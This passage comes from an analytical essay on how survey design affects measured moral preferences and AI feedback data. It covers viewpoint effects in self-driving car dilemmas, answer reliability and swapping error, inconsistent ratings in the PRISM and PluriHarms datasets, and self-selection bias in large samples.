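*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) tested whether the effect of viewpoint persists when more lives are at stake. In two German experiments, with 325 and 365 participants, people weighed one passenger's life against the lives of one, two, five or ten pedestrians. In two more, with 312 and 388 participants, they weighed one pedestrian's life against the lives of up to ten passengers. Participants in the pedestrian's role were always the most willing to sacrifice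 the passengers, and those in the passenger's role were always the least willing. The difference between the two roles had an effect size (Cohen's w) of .22 to .26, where .1 conventionally counts as small and .3 as medium.

The disagreement narrowed but did not disappear when more pedestrians were at risk. In the second experiment, even most people in the passenger's role said they would sacrifice the one passenger to save two or more pedestrians. Some of them might have said so only to avoid looking selfish. Mayer and colleagues checked this in a fifth experiment with an indirect questioning method, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell what any individual answered. They found no evidence that a wish to look good explained people's willingness to sacrifice themselves.

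Viewpoint matters less when respondents don't imagine their own lives clearly at risk. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, showed 184 people traffic dilemmas in virtual reality. Viewpoint made no significant difference to their choices between children and adults, or between pedestrians on a sidewalk and pedestrians on the road. It also made little difference when the car could swerve into a parked van, because nearly everyone wanted it to. When the alternative was a cliff, however, people in the passenger's position were much less willing to endanger the car's occupants. Compared with passengers, the odds of accepting this were 5.3 times as high for observers and 3.6 times as high for pedestrians.

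Moral surveys usually ask respondents to answer as observers, a viewpoint that may not be neutral. In the experiments by Mayer and colleagues, observers tended to side with the larger group. When there were more pedestrians, observers answered more like people in the pedestrian's role. In the larger of the two experiments with extra passengers, they answered almost exactly like people in the passenger's role. Observers may also be less confident. In the virtual reality dilemma between children and adults, observers who chose to endanger the adults rated their confidence at 36 out of 100, compared with 56 to 59 for people who saw the scene as pedestrians.

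Frank and colleagues found that their observers answered much like passengers, and they suggest that this was because most participants often used cars. Their data give this explanation little support. How often people used a car did not predict their choices in the American studies, and in Denmark frequent car users were slightly less willing to kill pedestrians. If car use did affect which viewpoint people take, a survey could produce a spurious gap between a country where most people drive and one where most people walk, because their residents would imagine the same scene from different positions.

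None of these experiments settles whether a change of viewpoint affects all groups equally. Frank and colleagues tested this only for parents of young children and found no significant difference from other participants. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large difference, because the confidence interval runs from an odds ratio for taking the passenger's viewpoint that is about a third as large among parents to one that is ten times as large. They did not test whether viewpoint affected Americans and Danes differently, and the two sets of studies differ too much in design to answer that question by comparing them.

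Mayer and colleagues come closest to comparing groups. They ran each pair of experiments once with a mostly young and female sample from around a university and once with an online panel whose average age was almost 50. The viewpoint had a similar effect in both samples, which suggests that it would bias a comparison of younger and older Germans only a little, but they did not formally test whether the effect differed between the samples. Kallioinen and colleagues ran a second study with 368 people from 24 countries but did not include country in their models.

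### Quick and considered answers

Time pressure had a larger effect than viewpoint in the first American study. Of the participants given 5 seconds to answer, 21.5 percent would have killed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5 percent of those given 30 seconds (odds ratio 0.44). A later study set one pedestrian against two passengers. Among people in the pedestrian's role, 4.3 percent would have killed the pedestrian under time pressure and 60.0 percent without it, but each figure comes from only about 50 people. Frank and colleagues conclude that people intuitively refuse to harm an innocent pedestrian and that deliberation makes them weigh the number of lives.

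How they excluded participants weakens this conclusion. The survey software could not enforce the time limits, so they removed everyone in the 5-second condition who took more than 7 seconds, and everyone in the 30-second condition who took less. In the first study this eliminated a quarter of the sample. It also meant comparing people who answered quickly with people who answered slowly, and these groups may differ in their views as well as their speed. The Danish laboratory enforced the limits, kept everyone, and found a weaker effect in the same direction, with an odds ratio of 0.71.

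In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) asked participants which of two people or animals in the road they would spare. A time limit of about 4 seconds produced no clear change, probably because participants gave 72 to 82 percent of their answers within that time even without a limit. With only 1.2 to 1.6 seconds, their preference for sparing the young over the old became weaker. Sütfeld and colleagues could not tell whether participants were misidentifying the victims or had no time to weigh them up.

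If severe time pressure mainly adds random errors, it should also shrink measured gaps between groups, as the misclicks did in the earlier example. Neither team tested whether time pressure affected some groups more than others.

### Drawings, text and virtual reality

Small details of a drawing can change people's answers. In another study, Frank and colleagues showed 302 people a car with one passenger, in either the front or the back seat. The car drove itself and the drawing had no steering wheel, so the seat should not have mattered. Yet the odds that participants chose to kill the pedestrian were 2.23 times as high when the passenger sat in the back. Participants apparently held the person in the usual driver's seat partly responsible for what the car did.

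A misleading drawing can even reverse a result. When Frank and colleagues showed 608 people a pedestrian crossing at a red light, participants were less willing to kill that pedestrian than one who was crossing properly. The researchers suspected that people had taken the red light to be the car's. In a Danish study, they added a green light for the car, and the odds of killing the pedestrian were 3.63 times as high when the pedestrian was breaking the law. The Danish study differed in other ways too, but the misread light is the most plausible reason for the reversal. Traffic lights look different in different places, so a misreading like this could easily be more common in one country than in another.

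Virtual reality replaces the drawing with a scene that surrounds the viewer. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, reports large differences from text for the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a man off a bridge to his death. In one of these experiments, *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016), 10 percent of people who read the dilemma said that pushing him was acceptable, and 10 percent said they would do it. In virtual reality, 63.3 percent pushed him. A later comparison in the review, with 107 people, found a much smaller difference, with 30.8 percent for text and 43 percent for virtual reality.

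The medium affects judgments of driving dilemmas less than judgments of the footbridge dilemma. Sütfeld and colleagues had 85 people judge both realistic scenes and text labels. About half used a headset and the rest a desktop screen. A second study, with 93 people, used headsets throughout. In every condition, participants spared children in about 90 percent of cases and the elderly in about 10 percent. The medium may have less influence here because participants mostly choose which victim matters more, whereas the footbridge dilemma brings a rule against killing into conflict with the aim of saving more lives.

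The exception was old age: in the second study, participants valued elderly people more when they saw them in a realistic scene than when they read the word "elderly". The shift was 4.6 in log-odds, compared with an overall penalty of 6.9 for being elderly. A text label may make age more salient by removing everything else about the person. Participants may also have mistaken the elderly figures for younger adults, since some reported trouble telling the two apart.

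These experiments provide little evidence about gaps between groups. Sütfeld and colleagues found weak evidence that men and women favored female victims equally, whereas in the Moral Machine women favored them more than men did. They attribute the difference between the studies to their mostly student sample, and they did not test whether realistic scenes changed men's and women's answers by different amounts. There is some reason to expect text to affect groups unequally, because readers interpret written dilemmas differently depending on their background knowledge, language skills and cultural norms, as *Goodness behind a wheel* points out.

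### Questions and scales in AI feedback

The layout of a labeling task can also change the labels. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe an experiment by Kern and colleagues in which people marked tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. When the two questions appeared on separate screens instead of one, labelers marked more tweets as hateful and more as offensive. Models trained on the two-screen labels also performed better. Beck and colleagues found that labelers marked fewer tweets as they progressed through the task. The labelers may have tired, or a very hateful tweet may have made the ones after it seem mild. Telling labelers what their answers are for can also matter, because some override their own judgment to teach a norm when they believe they are training an AI system.

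Rewording the question has a less consistent effect. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare short clips of a vehicle in a simple game. Each move loses a point, a coin adds one, and reaching the goal adds 50. Suppose the vehicle picks up a coin in one clip while driving away from the goal, and in the other drives straight toward the goal without reaching it. Which clip is better depends on whether "better" means more points so far, which favors the first, or wiser decisions, which favors the second. The researchers tried to steer people toward one meaning or the other by changing only the question, which worked in some settings but not in others. Training people beforehand worked more reliably.

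Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report their main results for all participants together, so these results do not show whether some groups were easier to steer. The results also apply only indirectly to chatbots, because the meanings they compared differ over a sequence of decisions but are mostly the same when an annotator judges a single reply.

The most detailed recent evidence on response scales comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI responses on five qualities, including toxicity, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then trained seven language models on three versions of the toxicity ratings. One version kept all five points, another merged them into three, and the last kept only "agree" and "disagree". All three made the models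 less toxic, with an effect of 0.242 for the five-point version, 0.225 for the three-point version and 0.198 for the two-point version. The five-point effect was about 22 percent larger than the two-point effect.

Everyone in this study answered on the five-point scale, and the researchers merged the answers into fewer categories afterward. The experiment measures what developers lose by discarding detail, but it cannot show how people would have answered with only two options. The two-point version also left out all neutral ratings, so part of its disadvantage may come from having less data. Ali and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, which found that reward models learned more easily from ratings than from pairwise choices, while raters agreed about equally often in both formats.

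Ali and colleagues found group gaps on the five-point scale. Men, for example, rated the same responses as less toxic than women did. They did not check whether these gaps remained on the shorter scales, and merging categories can easily hide a gap. Suppose that in group A, 60 percent strongly agree that a response is toxic, 20 percent agree and 20 percent disagree, while in group B, 20 percent strongly agree, 60 percent agree and 20 percent disagree. The average rating is 4.2 in group A and 3.8 in group B, but on a two-point scale 80 percent of each group agree.

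### Measuring how much people care

Even a scale with several points can hide how much people care. Likert items, which ask how strongly someone agrees with or favors something, let respondents give the strongest answer to every question. The top category then combines people who would act on their opinion with people who merely approve or are repeating their party's position. The Moral Machine's sliders have the same weakness, since a visitor can push all nine to the end.

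Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten's *Who cares?* (2024) compared Likert items with quadratic voting, in which respondents spend a fixed budget of credits on votes for or against several proposals. One vote on a proposal takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9, so the second vote adds 3 credits and the third adds 5. A respondent who wants to use the budget well keeps adding votes on a proposal until the next one is no longer worth the credits. Someone who cares twice as much about one proposal as about another should therefore cast about twice as many votes on it.

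The researchers randomly assigned 3,551 American adults to one of three formats, each covering the same ten policies. One group answered seven-point Likert items. Another answered the same items and also rated how important each issue was to them. The third had 100 credits to spend on votes. To see which answers predicted behavior, the researchers let respondents donate part of a possible $100 lottery prize to groups campaigning on gun control or immigration. Four months later, some could also write to their senators about abortion and the minimum wage.

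Votes generally predicted behavior better than Likert answers did. The researchers measured how much behavior changed between the lowest and highest answers on each scale. The change was larger with votes than with Likert items by 0.59 standard deviations for donations on gun control, 0.37 for donations on immigration and 0.68 for letters about abortion, but the difference was close to zero for letters about the minimum wage. Adding the importance question to the Likert items gave a smaller and less consistent improvement. Quadratic voting was also more demanding, and 6 percent of respondents dropped out, compared with 1 percent in the other formats.

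The response format also changed the measured gap between men and women. On the Likert item, nearly all respondents strongly favored equal pay for men and women, so answers barely differed by gender. With quadratic voting, the share of women rose steadily with the number of votes cast for equal pay. Respondents were assigned to formats at random, so differences between the samples are unlikely to explain this result. The Likert item hid a difference in how much men and women cared. Support for paid parental leave showed a similar pattern, with people who had or planned to have young children casting more votes for it. The article shows these gaps in graphs but does not formally test whether they differ between formats.

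Votes have their own bias, because they measure how much someone cares about an issue relative to the others on the list. A person who cares equally about four of the ten issues and not at all about the rest can buy five votes on each of the four, while someone who cares just as strongly about all ten can buy only three on each. If women had fewer competing priorities on this list than men, they would cast more votes for equal pay even if both cared about it equally. Cavaillé and colleagues acknowledge that equal numbers of votes may not mean equal concern, but they did not test how a different list would change the results.

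## People who answer the same question differently

Many people change their answer when they see the same question again, even with no change in wording or scale to explain it. Researchers measure this with intra-respondent reliability, the share of people who answer an identical question the same way both times.

### Repeating the question

It is hard to test people's consistency fairly by asking them the same question twice. If months pass in between, people may have learned something that justifies a new answer, and the least consistent people may have dropped out. If only minutes pass, people may remember their first answer and repeat it. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) addressed these problems by repeating a question within the same survey, after several similar ones. Most of its questions were conjoint choices between two options, such as political candidates.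 The procedure came from *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026), in which none of the 9,472 respondents reported seeing a question twice.

Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0 percent of Jenke and King's respondents changed their answer, compared with the 50 percent expected if everyone had flipped a coin. The problem predates online panels. In an American election study from 1948, between 11 and 33 percent of people changed their answer within a month when asked how they would vote.

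Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published conjoint studies with new American respondents. Each person made five choices and then saw the first one again, with the left and right options swapped. Across the studies, 73.0 to 80.7 percent of respondents chose the same option both times. In a separate survey that repeated questions after about a week, 79.5 percent of conjoint choices stayed the same, compared with 86.7 to 97.4 percent of answers to three ordinary questions about policy and party. Answers in the Moral Machine may be about as unreliable as those in other conjoint studies, but its dilemmas are more lopsided than most political choices.

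The best retests of moral dilemmas concern kidney transplants. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, including the years of life they would gain, their number of dependents and their past crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session, in a new layout each time. The researchers recruited 1,410 people and analyzed the answers of the 404 who completed at least three valid sessions. On average, these people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the dilemma.

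The kidney results measure how often people depart from their usual answer, while Jenke and King's 23 percent measures how often people give two different answers to a repeated question. The first measure makes people look more stable. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20 percent of the time will give two different answers to a repeated question 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.20 × 0.80). On Jenke and King's measure, the kidney results therefore correspond to roughly 11 to 32 percent. The real figure may be higher, because people who dropped out may have been less consistent than those who stayed.

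How consistently people answer depends heavily on the dilemma. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two earlier kidney studies, with 30 and 82 people and up to ten sessions each. In one dilemma of the larger study, patient A would gain 20 years of life and could work 30 hours a week, while patient B would gain 10 years and could not work. Patient A received 99.7 percent of the choices, and people gave their usual answer 99.6 percent of the time. In another dilemma, the patient who would gain more years had no dependents and had waited less time. Choices split 53 to 47, and people gave their usual answer 86.4 percent of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 8 to 20 percent of participants reversed their judgment on whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

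Retests of preferences between AI responses are rarer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68.0 percent of them. The rate was 73.9 percent for answers they had first called "much better" and 58.6 percent for "slightly better". A switch to a tie counted as a change, so these rates would probably have been somewhat higher if ties had not been allowed. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that developers lose useful information when they discard ratings of preference strength.

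People can be much more consistent when they describe responses than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. When they later rated the same pair in reverse order, their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points. Different annotators still agreed only moderately, scoring 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Individual inconsistency therefore probably doesn't explain all of their disagreement.

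### Swapping error

Clayton and colleagues translate reliability into a swapping error, the probability that a recorded two-way choice is the opposite of what the respondent prefers. They write it as τ (tau). A person gives the same answer twice if both answers are correct, with probability (1 − τ)², or if both are swapped, with probability τ². This assumes that the two errors are independent. Adding the probabilities gives:

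reliability = (1 − τ)² + τ² = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

Solving for τ, on the assumption that people do better than a coin flip, gives:

τ = [1 − √(2 × reliability − 1)] / 2

If a quarter of people change their answer when asked the same question again, reliability is 75 percent and about 15 percent of the recorded answers are wrong, so τ is about 0.15. In the eight conjoint studies, τ was between about 0.11 and 0.16.

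The formula also shows what happens to a group's average answer. People who prefer an option choose it with probability 1 − τ, and people who prefer the other one choose it by mistake with probability τ. If p is the true share who prefer the option, then:

observed share = p(1 − τ) + (1 − p)τ = p(1 − 2τ) + τ

Suppose that 90 percent of a population would have a car spare the younger person, and that each answer has a 15 percent chance (τ = 0.15) of being the opposite of what the respondent prefers. The survey would then record 78 percent in favor of sparing the younger person (0.90 × 0.70 + 0.15). The true chance that two randomly chosen people disagree is 18 percent (2 × 0.90 × 0.10), but the survey would give 34 percent (2 × 0.78 × 0.22). Nearly half of the measured disagreement between individuals would come from these reversed answers.

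Swapping errors pull every share toward 50 percent but not past it. A reward model trained on these answers would therefore still favor the younger person, but with a score difference of about 1.27 instead of 2.20.

The corrected share is (observed share − τ) / (1 − 2τ), and the corrected AMCE is the observed AMCE divided by 1 − 2τ. Nobody knows τ for the Moral Machine. If it were 0.15, the corrected AMCE for age would be 0.70 instead of 0.49.

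Noise can change the gap between two groups in any direction, because the groups may differ in reliability as well as in their views. The table shows four invented cases.

| Effect on the gap | True share, A and B | τ, A and B | Observed share, A and B | True gap (A − B) | Observed gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it | 80% and 60% | 0.15 and 0.15 | 71% and 57% | 20 points | 14 points |
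| Creates it | 80% and 80% | 0.05 and 0.20 | 77% and 68% | 0 points | 9 points |
| Enlarges it | 80% and 70% | 0.05 and 0.20 | 77% and 62% | 10 points | 15 points |
| Reverses it | 80% and 75% | 0.20 and 0.05 | 68% and 72.5% | 5 points | −4.5 points |

In the second row, both groups have a true share of 0.80, but the survey shows 0.77 and 0.68 because group B answers less reliably. A researcher who saw only these results would report a cultural or political difference that does not exist. If the two groups are equally unreliable, as in the first row, noise can only shrink the gap.

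Clayton and colleagues applied their correction to 4,422 differences between subgroups in the eight studies. It enlarged about 82 percent of them, shrank 12 percent and reversed 5 percent. Three of their cases show how much can change:

- Democrats and Republicans seemed to have nearly the same preferences about neighborhoods. After the correction, Democrats were about four percentage points more opposed to the richest communities.
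- Republicans seemed more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who worked as house cleaners. The correction reversed this.
- Men and women seemed to differ by four points in how they judged immigrants who had once entered the country without authorization. The corrected difference was half a point and no longer statistically significant.

These percentages don't predict how often noise distorts gaps between ordinary demographic groups. Some of the subgroups were defined by attentiveness or response speed, and such groups are especially likely to differ in reliability. But demographic groups differ in reliability too. Clayton and colleagues often found lower reliability among younger, non-white and male respondents. In Jenke and King's surveys, the oldest respondents changed their answers about 11 percentage points less often than the youngest.

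The eight replications used only American respondents, so they can't show how much reliability varies between countries. It is still possible to check whether noise alone could explain the country differences in the Moral Machine. If τ is the same for every dilemma, it multiplies all of a country's AMCEs by the same factor, so noisier answers would make all of that country's preferences look weaker. The Southern cluster does not fit this pattern, because its preference for humans over pets was weaker than elsewhere while its preference for the young was stronger. Noise could more easily explain part of the Eastern cluster's weaker preference for the young, but then its other preferences should be weaker too.

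### Why people change their answers

Researchers have argued for decades about why people give different answers when asked the same question again. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their answers in earlier surveys. He concluded that many of the answers were "non-attitudes", given by people who had no real opinion on the issue.

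Christopher Achen in 1975 and Robert Erikson in 1979 later used statistical models to argue that people have real and fairly stable opinions, which survey questions measure badly. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder reached a similar conclusion in 2008 by combining several questions on each issue. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a third account in 1992, in which people hold many conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind, so the answer is a constructed preference. They also complained that "measurement error" had become little more than another name for unexplained variation.

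Jenke and King reject both non-attitudes and flawed questions as the main cause of changed answers. They argue that if most people had no opinions, survey researchers could not have replicated so many findings about public opinion. To test whether flawed questions were to blame, they took four questions from the 2008 American National Election Survey and rewrote them to follow best practice. Two of the new versions produced slightly more changed answers and two slightly fewer, but no difference was statistically significant.

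Jenke and King also tested Zaller and Feldman's account. If people change their answers because different considerations come to mind, showing them the same preceding question both times should make them more consistent. They tried five such questions, and the share of people who changed their answers stayed almost the same.

Wording may still bias answers despite these results. A loaded word can push people's first and second answers equally far in the same direction, so that they answer consistently but the average is wrong. High reliability therefore does not rule out a framing effect, and people may be no more reliable once the effect is removed.

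Jenke and King's explanation is that human decisions are partly random, even when people know what they want. In one experiment, they told respondents that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being better for them and the country, and that candidate B had a one-in-four chance. Respondents then voted in races for four separate offices. Someone who wanted the best result would choose A every time, but 45 percent of respondents did not. Across eight such experiments, an average of 50.5 percent of people departed from the best choice. Psychologists call one version of this behavior probability matching, in which people choose an option about as often as they expect it to be right.

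This is only indirect evidence about how people answer repeated questions. Someone who gives A three offices and B one may be spreading the risk on purpose, and might divide the votes the same way the next day. In one of the eight experiments, respondents divided ten votes between the candidates in a single election, which doesn't require randomness.

Other results from Jenke and King suggest that how often people change their answers depends a good deal on the question and on how much attention they pay. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53 percent changed their answer to a long question asking them to place themselves on a seven-point scale of environmental regulation. That comparison exaggerates the effect of complexity, because moving one point counts as a change. Attention has a clearer effect. When people had only two seconds to make a conjoint choice, their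 answers were about as consistent as if they had flipped a coin. With six seconds, 26 percent changed their answer. Among people who took as long as they liked, the figure leveled off at about 22 percent after 10 seconds. People who said they were very preoccupied when they started the survey changed their answers 13 percentage points more often than those who were not preoccupied at all.

Haste and distraction explain some of the changed answers, but a large share remains even when people take their time. Jenke and King call these remaining changes intrinsic randomness. Their experiments make simple wording faults an unlikely cause, but they can't fully distinguish random variation in the answers of someone with a clear preference from the uncertainty of someone with a weak one.

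The cause of the inconsistency determines whether the correction works. Suppose reliability is 75 percent, meaning that a quarter of people change their answer when asked again. Everyone might have a view but give an answer that contradicts it about 15 percent of the time. Or half of the population might have firm views and always answer accordingly, while the other half has no view and flips a coin. Half of the coin-flippers, or a quarter of the population, would then change their answer, so the reliability is the same. If 90 percent of the people with views favor sparing the young, a survey of the second population would show 70 percent in favor. The correction would raise this to 78 percent, which is still below the 90 percent among people with views and has no meaning for the rest.

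Distinguishing these two populations requires repeating the question more than once. If each person answered ten times, about a fifth of the first population would give the same answer every time, compared with half of the second.

The kidney studies come close to this test. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, each repeated dilemma appeared up to 20 times. On the three controversial dilemmas, people gave their usual answer about 87 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 14 points. If everyone had the same error rate, chance would produce only about 8 to 11 points. Some people are evidently much less stable than others, so a single τ for the whole population is a simplification.

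### Harder dilemmas

The correction also assumes that τ is about the same for every question in a survey. Clayton and colleagues tested this by asking people to choose between two news articles that differed in source and headline. Two separate samples judged each of the 48 possible combinations twice. If some combinations were harder to answer reliably, the same ones should have had low reliability in both samples. The correlation between the samples was 0.23, which could be due to chance. When the researchers compared types of respondents, the correlation was 0.85. They concluded that reliability depends on who answers and hardly at all on the options.

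The kidney studies contradict this for moral dilemmas. Keswani and colleagues varied the difficulty of their six repeated dilemmas. Seven of the eight features favored one patient and one favored the other in the easiest two, while the features split four to four in the hardest two. People's answers were clearly more stable on the easiest pair than on the other four. Their answers were also less stable on dilemmas where their earlier choices implied that they valued the two patients almost equally.

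Using the same τ for uncontroversial and controversial dilemmas can give impossible results. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, people departed from their usual answer less than 1 percent of the time on the uncontroversial dilemmas and about 13 percent of the time on the controversial ones, an average of about 7 percent. In one dilemma, patient A received 99.7 percent of the choices, and using the average to correct that share would raise it to 108 percent. The average would also correct the controversial dilemmas too little.

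The two sets of findings may both be right for the questions they cover. Political conjoint studies combine features at random, so one option is rarely better in nearly every respect. Clayton and colleagues did change reliability by using artificially extreme options, and Jenke and King found somewhat fewer changed answers when the options differed more. Moral surveys contain many lopsided choices. In Bigman and Gray's two-option question, 99.6 percent of people chose to have a car save more lives, so τ cannot have been higher than 0.4 percent there. To correct a moral survey, a researcher would need to repeat both easy and hard dilemmas and estimate τ separately for each kind.

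Keswani and colleagues argue that the link with difficulty shows that changed answers are not just random noise. But many models of random choice, including the Bradley-Terry model, predict the same link. In these models, a person whose values never changed would still answer close dilemmas inconsistently, because the two options would have almost equal scores. The link is therefore evidence against a constant τ, but choices could still be partly random.

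Their evidence of change over time is a better argument, because purely random errors would not grow with time. They fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. The more time had passed between two sessions, the less the two models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

People also changed in different ways. The researchers split participants at the median by how consistently they answered the repeated dilemmas and, separately, by how much their models agreed from one session to the next. The 147 people who were stable on both measures came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. The 153 who were unstable on both kept using many features and shifted the weights among them. Records of choices can't show whether someone who simplifies has thought the matter through or is merely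 tired.

Unstable answers are also harder for AI models to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network for each participant on some of that person's choices and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Some of the extra error was unavoidable, because if 15 percent of a person's recorded choices are wrong, even a model that matched their preferences perfectly would appear to be wrong 15 percent of the time. However, for the unstable group, models trained on three of the four sessions tested also became less accurate as participants made more choices, which again suggests some real change.

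### Contradictory ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM and a second preference dataset, PluriHarms. In PRISM they found 683 pairs of closely similar items that the same person had rated, and in 136 of these pairs the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They kept the 44 pairs in which the message, reply and AI model were identical, and the scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average.

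One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These proportions are weak evidence about annotators in general. The 44 cases include only people who contradicted themselves by at least 15 points, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The researchers also inferred the cause largely from the content. If they could not imagine why anyone would have a preference about a reply, they usually classified the contradiction as a non-attitude. They classified all 18 contradictions about greetings and similar exchanges this way, but that result follows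 almost directly from the method. PRISM participants often saw several replies at once, so a greeting might also have scored low because a better one appeared next to it.

Ghafouri and colleagues also state that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar items they rated. This is hard to reconcile with the 136 conflicting pairs out of 683, or 20 percent. It is close to the rate in one of their supplementary checks, which covers 43,933 pairs. That larger set probably includes different replies to the same message, since each opening message in PRISM received up to four replies. Someone who scores a good reply 90 and a bad one 30 has not contradicted themselves. Even among the 136 conflicting pairs, only 65 had identical replies.

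In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The dataset contains no exact repetitions, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 16.7 percent of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5.0 percent for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs and 24.2 percent for two requests for help with manipulating a nuclear reactor. One person rated the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0.

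A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and it is debatable whether the two reactor prompts are. One asks how to override control systems while "ignoring alarms", and the other asks for a plan to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns. Annotators as a group rated the first about 15 points more harmful, so some of the apparent inconsistency may be a reaction to a difference that many people noticed. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey with reworded prompts. About 13 percent of participants gave inconsistent ratings, but that is only two of 15 people.

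Their most consequential claim is that inconsistent annotators are also more lenient. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and measured inconsistency as the variation in a person's ratings within a theme divided by the variation expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. People with a below-median ratio, the more consistent half, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest. The correlation between the ratio and a person's average harm rating was −0.65.

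Prompts on the same theme can differ a great deal in how harmful they are, and someone who notices the differences will get a higher ratio, so this ratio does not measure whether people contradict themselves. In another test, Ghafouri and colleagues expected annotators to rate a question about gaining the trust of children under 12 as more harmful than a similar question about teenagers. Annotators who did so would look less consistent on this measure.

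A ceiling effect could also produce the link with leniency. Suppose a strict annotator gives 100 to every prompt about child harm and low ratings to harmless prompts on other themes. The child harm ratings don't vary, because the scale stops at 100, but the person's ratings as a whole vary widely, so the ratio for that theme is zero. A more lenient annotator who sees the same differences in severity might rate the child harm prompts between 60 and 90 and get a much higher ratio. Dividing by each person's overall variation doesn't remove this effect. To show that unstable annotators are more lenient, researchers would have to repeat identical prompts, preferably ones that most people rate near the middle of the scale.

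The same uncertainty affects the finding that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent half and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The 18.6 percent figure may combine these counts, since their total of 28 would be close to 18.6 percent of a set of 150 prompts. If the ratio partly measures strictness, removing people with high ratios removes lenient people, and more prompts will count as harmful. Developers who filtered their annotators this way could remove real moral disagreement, thinking it was noise.

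In an analysis of 97 annotators that did not use repeated questions, Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, gender, race, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the variation in this ratio. If noise is equal in two groups, it can only shrink the gap between them. However, Clayton and colleagues, who did repeat their questions, found clear differences in reliability between types of respondents. Until someone repeats identical items in a large preference dataset, the results from conjoint surveys are the better guide, and they are a reason to measure reliability separately in each group before comparing averages.

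## Who answers

People who answer every question consistently can still misrepresent their country if they differ from the people who didn't take part. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter give the example of a survey that measures how many Americans lack health insurance by inviting people in doctors' waiting rooms. It will underestimate the number, because people in waiting rooms are more likely than others to have insurance. The Moral Machine invited no one, so its participants selected themselves. Self-selection distorts a result whenever the decision to take part is related to the answer.

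### What a huge sample is worth

A large number of volunteers does not solve this problem. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares a survey to tasting soup. One spoonful is enough to judge a pot of any size, provided that someone has stirred it. In a survey, random selection does the stirring. The error in a survey's average depends on three things:

sample average − population average = ρ × √[(1 − f) / f] × σ

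Here f is the fraction of the population that took part, σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between taking part and the answer. If supporters of a policy are more likely to take part than opponents, ρ is positive and the survey overstates support. Random selection keeps ρ very close to zero. The equation is exact if the recorded answers are people's real answers.

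The same error can be expressed as a loss of sample size. For a random sample of n people from a large population, the expected squared error is about σ²/n. Setting this equal to the square of the error above and solving for n gives the effective sample size:

n_eff ≈ [f / (1 − f)] / ρ²

Suppose that 100,000 people volunteer from a population of 50 million and that ρ is 0.005. Then f is 0.002, ρ² is 0.000025, and the effective sample size is about 80. The volunteers' answers estimate the population average no more accurately than the answers of 80 randomly chosen people would. Survey reports often give a different "effective sample size", which accounts only for the precision lost through weighting, not for this selection bias, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out.

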